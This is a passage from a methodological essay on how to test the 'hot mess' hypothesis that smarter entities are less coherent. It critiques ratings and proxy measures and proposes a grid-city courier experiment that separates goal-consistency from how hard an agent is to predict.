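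With paired comparisons, one person can answer ten questions and another five hundred, and experts can compare only entities they know. Elo scores also show how far apart two entities are, whereas a rank depends on what else is on the list. But they assume that the raters' choices fit on a single scale. Suppose 60 percent of raters find an oak more coherent than an ant, 60 percent find the ant more coherent than a charity, and 60 percent find the charity more coherent than the oak. No three Elo scores can reproduce these results. Such a cycle would be evidence that "coherent" covers several properties.

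None of these changes removes a bias that the raters share. If people call a sea anemone more coherent than a crow because the crow puzzles them, collecting more comparisons will only measure that mistake more precisely. A clearer question doesn't help someone who mistakes an entity's plan for confusion, and preregistration only commits researchers to the biased measure in advance. Letting experts judge what they know could help more, but few people know both crows and charities well, so comparisons between categories would still come mostly from people who know little about at least one of the entities.

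### Replacing the ratings with measurements

Sohl-Dickstein thinks it would be even better to replace the ratings with objective attributes. For intelligence, he proposes parameter count or training compute for machine learning models, brain size relative to body size for animals, and IQ for humans. Each measure involves choices that can change how the entities rank.

The compute needed to train a language model grows roughly with its number of parameters multiplied by the amount of text it learns from. A model with 10 billion parameters trained on 2 trillion words therefore needs more compute than one with 40 billion parameters trained on 0.3 trillion, since 10 × 2 = 20 and 40 × 0.3 = 12. The second model is "smarter" if we rank them by parameter count, but the first is if we rank them by compute. Neither measure includes how long a model reasons before it answers.

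The encephalization quotient divides the mass of an animal's brain by the mass expected for a body of that size. It can't be applied to organisms without brains, such as oaks. The expected mass is proportional to body mass raised to some power, which the researcher has to choose. If a 1-kilogram animal has a 10-gram brain and a 1,000-kilogram animal has a 1,200-gram brain, the larger animal scores 20 percent higher with a power of 2/3, but the smaller one scores almost 50 percent higher with a power of 3/4.

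IQ compares people with others of about their age on a particular set of tasks, and few of the public figures on the list are likely to volunteer for a test. Sohl-Dickstein suggests no measure of intelligence for organizations. The available measures have no common scale, so researchers could use them to test the trend within a category but not to compare a person with an image classifier.

Coherence is even harder to measure, and Sohl-Dickstein writes that finding good measures of it would be a major research contribution in itself. For machine learning models, he suggests testing how well performance holds up when the task or the random seed changes slightly. The error-incoherence that Hägele and colleagues later measured is one version of this. Researchers have to decide which changes should make no difference. For example, a booking assistant should treat "a table for four" and "dinner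 for four" as the same request, but "a table for forty" as a different one.

For living things and organizations, he proposes finding a limited resource, such as food, time or money, and measuring the share that goes to activities not directly linked to survival and reproduction or to the organization's mission. Here are two invented charities:

| | Charity A | Charity B |
|---|---|---|
| Staff time spent helping people | 60% | 75% |
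| Staff time spent raising money | 30% | 5% |
| Staff time spent on internal disputes | 10% | 20% |
| Incoherence if fundraising serves the mission | 10% | 20% |
| Incoherence if it does not | 40% | 25% |

He mentions fundraising, play, learning and sexual signaling as cases without a clear answer. He hopes the effect will be large enough that such decisions don't matter, and says researchers should test whether they do.

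A more serious problem is that this measure assumes what the entity's goal is. A childless composer who has worked on her music every day for forty years has pursued one goal very consistently, but she has spent most of her time on something other than survival and reproduction. If cleverer animals play more and the researchers count play as waste, cleverer animals will look less coherent by definition, which would appear to support the hot mess hypothesis without testing it.

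### Several properties and several methods

No single measure is good enough, but researchers can check several imperfect ones against one another. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, proposed measuring several traits by several methods and comparing all the correlations. They reasoned that every score reflects both the trait and the method. They reexamined data from 1934 in which schoolchildren rated one another's courtesy and honesty. The two ratings correlated at 0.74, but the courtesy ratings correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The children were apparently recording a general opinion of each classmate.

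Campbell and Fiske set four requirements. Two different methods of measuring the same trait should agree substantially. They should agree more than measures that share neither trait nor method, and more than measures of different traits that use the same method. The traits should also relate to one another in the same pattern whichever method researchers use. Meeting the first requirement shows that the two methods pick up something in common, and meeting the others helps show that it is the intended trait.

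For the hot mess survey, the traits would be intelligence, goal-consistency and predictability, and the methods would be ratings and behavior. Researchers could measure predictability from behavior as the share of an entity's next actions that observers predict correctly. For goal-consistency, they could adapt tests of persistence. Everitt and colleagues asked language models to build a 15-block tower, which collapsed partway through the task, to see whether they would start again. They also describe tests in which people have to do more and more work for the same reward. But persistence doesn't always indicate consistency, because someone who stops when the reward is no longer worth the work may still be pursuing their goals consistently.

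The correlations between ratings and behavior might look like this invented example:

| | Tested ability | Goal-consistency in behavior | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence rating | 0.80 | 0.08 | −0.48 |
| Coherence rating | −0.41 | 0.24 | 0.72 |
| Predictability rating | −0.42 | 0.14 | 0.70 |

The intelligence ratings track tested ability well, with a correlation of 0.80. The coherence ratings should correlate most strongly with goal-consistency, but that correlation is only 0.24, compared with 0.72 for correct predictions, so they are in effect a second set of predictability ratings. Suppose also that the survey's intelligence and coherence ratings have a correlation of −0.33, while tested ability and goal-consistency in behavior have one of +0.10. The survey would then show coherence falling as intelligence rises, even though goal-consistency in behavior rises slightly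 with tested ability.

Researchers would need both methods to measure predictability, because people can be wrong about how well they predict. Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026), in *Perceived System Predictability*, developed a six-item scale of how predictable a system feels and used it in a study of 200 people and a program that classifies the sentiment of texts. When the program was more random, people predicted it less well but did not find it less predictable. Explanations of its output changed how predictable it felt without changing how well people predicted it. If the survey's raters were equally unaware of their failed predictions, the difficulty of modeling an entity may have affected their ratings less than it does in the example. Researchers would have to leave out the scale's item about whether there is "a consistent pattern in the system's behavior", since it is almost a coherence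 question.

People can also disagree with observers about how predictable they are. Campbell and Fiske report ratings of clinical psychologists by assessment staff, by teammates and by the psychologists themselves. For "unpredictable", the staff's ratings correlated at 0.34 with the teammates' ratings, but the teammates' ratings correlated at only 0.05 with the psychologists' self-ratings. For "talkative", the correlation between teammates' ratings and self-ratings was 0.43. The staff had access to the teammates' ratings, which may have increased agreement between those two groups.

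Unequal reliability complicates the comparison, because noisy coherence ratings will correlate weakly with everything. Marsh and colleagues (2026) extend the 1959 approach with latent correlations, which estimate how closely the traits themselves are related after correcting for measurement error. But even a perfect set of correlations can't fully separate the explanations, because entities that work against themselves are often harder to predict as a result. Researchers need cases in which goal-consistency and predictability vary independently, and the surest way to get them is to build the entities.

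### Chasers with a known goal

Psychologists already show people agents whose goals the researchers have chosen. In the maze experiments by Kryven and colleagues, people rated the intelligence of mice with known strategies, but not their coherence. Ji, Ward and Green (2023), in *Realistic and complex visual chasing behaviors trigger the perception of intentionality*, came closer to testing whether a better strategy makes a goal harder to see. Participants watched identical white discs move around a screen and had to identify the "wolf" that was chasing a "sheep" of another color.

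In the first experiment, 81 people identified a wolf that always headed straight for the sheep 46 percent of the time. When a human steered the wolf, they identified it only 27 percent of the time. Guessing would have given 5 percent. In the second, 42 people watched wolves that followed one of three programs:

| What the wolf does | How often it caught the sheep in simulations | How well people identified it |
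|---|---|---|
| Heads straight for the sheep | 38% | Best |
| Aims for where the sheep will be | 85% | Second best |
| Copies the sheep's moves until it is close | 99% | Worst |

All three wolves had the same goal, but the one that was worst at catching the sheep was the easiest to recognize. A capable agent could likewise look aimless because observers find it hard to model. However, Ji and colleagues asked participants to find the wolf in a crowd and did not ask how consistently it pursued the sheep. The catch rates also depend on the setup, because the fast sheep circled the edge of a closed area and usually outran a wolf that followed directly behind.

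### A proposed experiment with couriers

Nobody seems to have run the experiment proposed here. It uses software couriers that collect parcels in a small grid city and take them to a depot. Some bridges open and close on a timetable that every courier has.

The experimenters set each courier to plan either 2 or 20 moves ahead. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020) describes a suitable kind of agent, which searches for a plan with limited resources, carries out part of it and then plans again. The experimenters also set each courier's goal-consistency, which is the share of ten-move stretches in which it plans to bring parcels to the depot. In the other stretches, it plans to take delivered parcels back to where they came from. A courier with a goal-consistency of 1 always works for the depot, and one with 0.6 does so in a random 60 percent of stretches.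 A separate setting could add random wrong turns, since observers may judge accidents differently from sabotage.

Each planning level appears equally often with each level of goal-consistency, so the two are unrelated. The city must be laid out so that couriers that plan 2 moves ahead are slow but never get stuck. Otherwise, observers could reasonably mistake poor planning for inconsistency.

Outsiders see only the map and the courier's moves. Insiders also see the timetable and know that parcels belong at the depot, but nobody tells them how consistent a courier is. Each observer watches three complete runs and the first 20 moves of another, then predicts the next five moves. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025) describes an experiment in which people did this with scripted agents in a grid world. The observers then rate the courier's coherence, while other people rate its intelligence.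 Some observers should give ratings without making predictions, because Waytz and colleagues found that people who tried to predict a robot saw more of a mind in it.

The shortfall is the insiders' accuracy minus the outsiders'. Suppose it is 0.05 for couriers that plan 2 moves ahead and 0.45 for those that plan 20, because the latter take detours to reach bridges just as they open. The outsiders' coherence ratings would then depend on what they track. In this table, the ratings equal goal-consistency in the first case, 1 minus the shortfall in the second, and goal-consistency minus the shortfall in the third:

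| Courier | Only goal-consistency | Only modeling difficulty | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans 2 moves, goal-consistency 1 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Plans 20 moves, goal-consistency 1 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Plans 2 moves, goal-consistency 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.55 |
| Plans 20 moves, goal-consistency 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.15 |

If ratings track only goal-consistency, planning ability doesn't affect them. If they track only how hard a courier is to model, outsiders rate the better planners lower, regardless of sabotage, and insiders rate all four couriers the same. If ratings track both, outsiders give the same 0.55 to a clever courier that never strays from its goal and a simple one that often undoes its own work, while insiders give them 1 and 0.6, respectively. In the last two columns, better planners look less coherent, although planning and goal-consistency are unrelated.

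The "both" pattern could also appear if observers' ratings only reflected how often their predictions came true. To check this, the experimenters could add a courier that takes parcels back on a fixed schedule, in the last two of every five stretches. Its goal-consistency is 0.6, but anyone who notices the schedule can predict what it will do. Observers who still rate its coherence low are judging whether it works against itself, and those who rate it high are judging how predictable it is.

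It would also help to include couriers that are harder to predict but no better at planning. In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) tested 1,250 people on 25 programs that ranked social media posts. After seeing one ranked feed, participants predicted which of two new posts the program would rank higher. They did well even with programs that used a large language model, as long as the program followed a single familiar concept and applied it as they would. They did little better than chance with some very simple programs, such as ones that counted certain terms. So one courier could collect parcels addressed to hospitals, and another could collect parcels whose addresses contain an even number of vowels. If outsiders rate the second as less coherent, then being hard to predict lowers coherence ratings even when intelligence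 stays the same.

The experimenters should also confirm that the couriers behave as intended. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) provides a formal measure of how well a known utility function predicts an agent's behavior. But a courier that never strays from its goal could score low just because it plans badly, so the experimenters should follow Everitt and colleagues in comparing each courier with the best one that plans equally far ahead.

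### From couriers to companies and advanced AI

This experiment would test the ratings, not the hot mess hypothesis, because the experimenters decide how consistent the couriers are. The size of the effect might also differ outside the grid. *Modeling Human Inference of Others' Intentions in Complex Situations* (2018) compared people's guesses about others' goals with a model that reasons fully about every plan. The model matched people less well as the tasks became more complex, while the match for a model with more limited reasoning did not change. If people use shortcuts in complicated situations, they may judge a company quite differently from a courier. They also know companies mostly from the news, so one group of observers could read short reports about a courier's worst mistakes instead of watching it drive.

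Nobody can set the goal for an animal or a company, and the closest thing to an insider is a field biologist or an employee, who may also be biased. Campbell and Fiske note that self-ratings in the study of clinical psychologists leaned toward the favorable end, and employees might rate their employer just as favorably.

An AI system far beyond human ability may have no insiders. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) considers what an observer can work out about an AI in a new environment from its past behavior. It calls the AI weakly predictable if the observer can rule out at least one decision, and strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all but one. Weak predictability could be very valuable if the decision ruled out is dangerous. But researchers still could not measure the shortfall, because they could not find out how well a fully informed observer would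 do.

The researchers could also vary how much the observers know. They could show some people the whole bridge timetable, others half of it and others none, then measure how quickly coherence ratings fall as the gap in knowledge between courier and observer grows. Extending that trend to advanced AI would be risky, because a person who sees the timetable immediately understands the courier's detour but might not understand a superhuman plan even after seeing every step.
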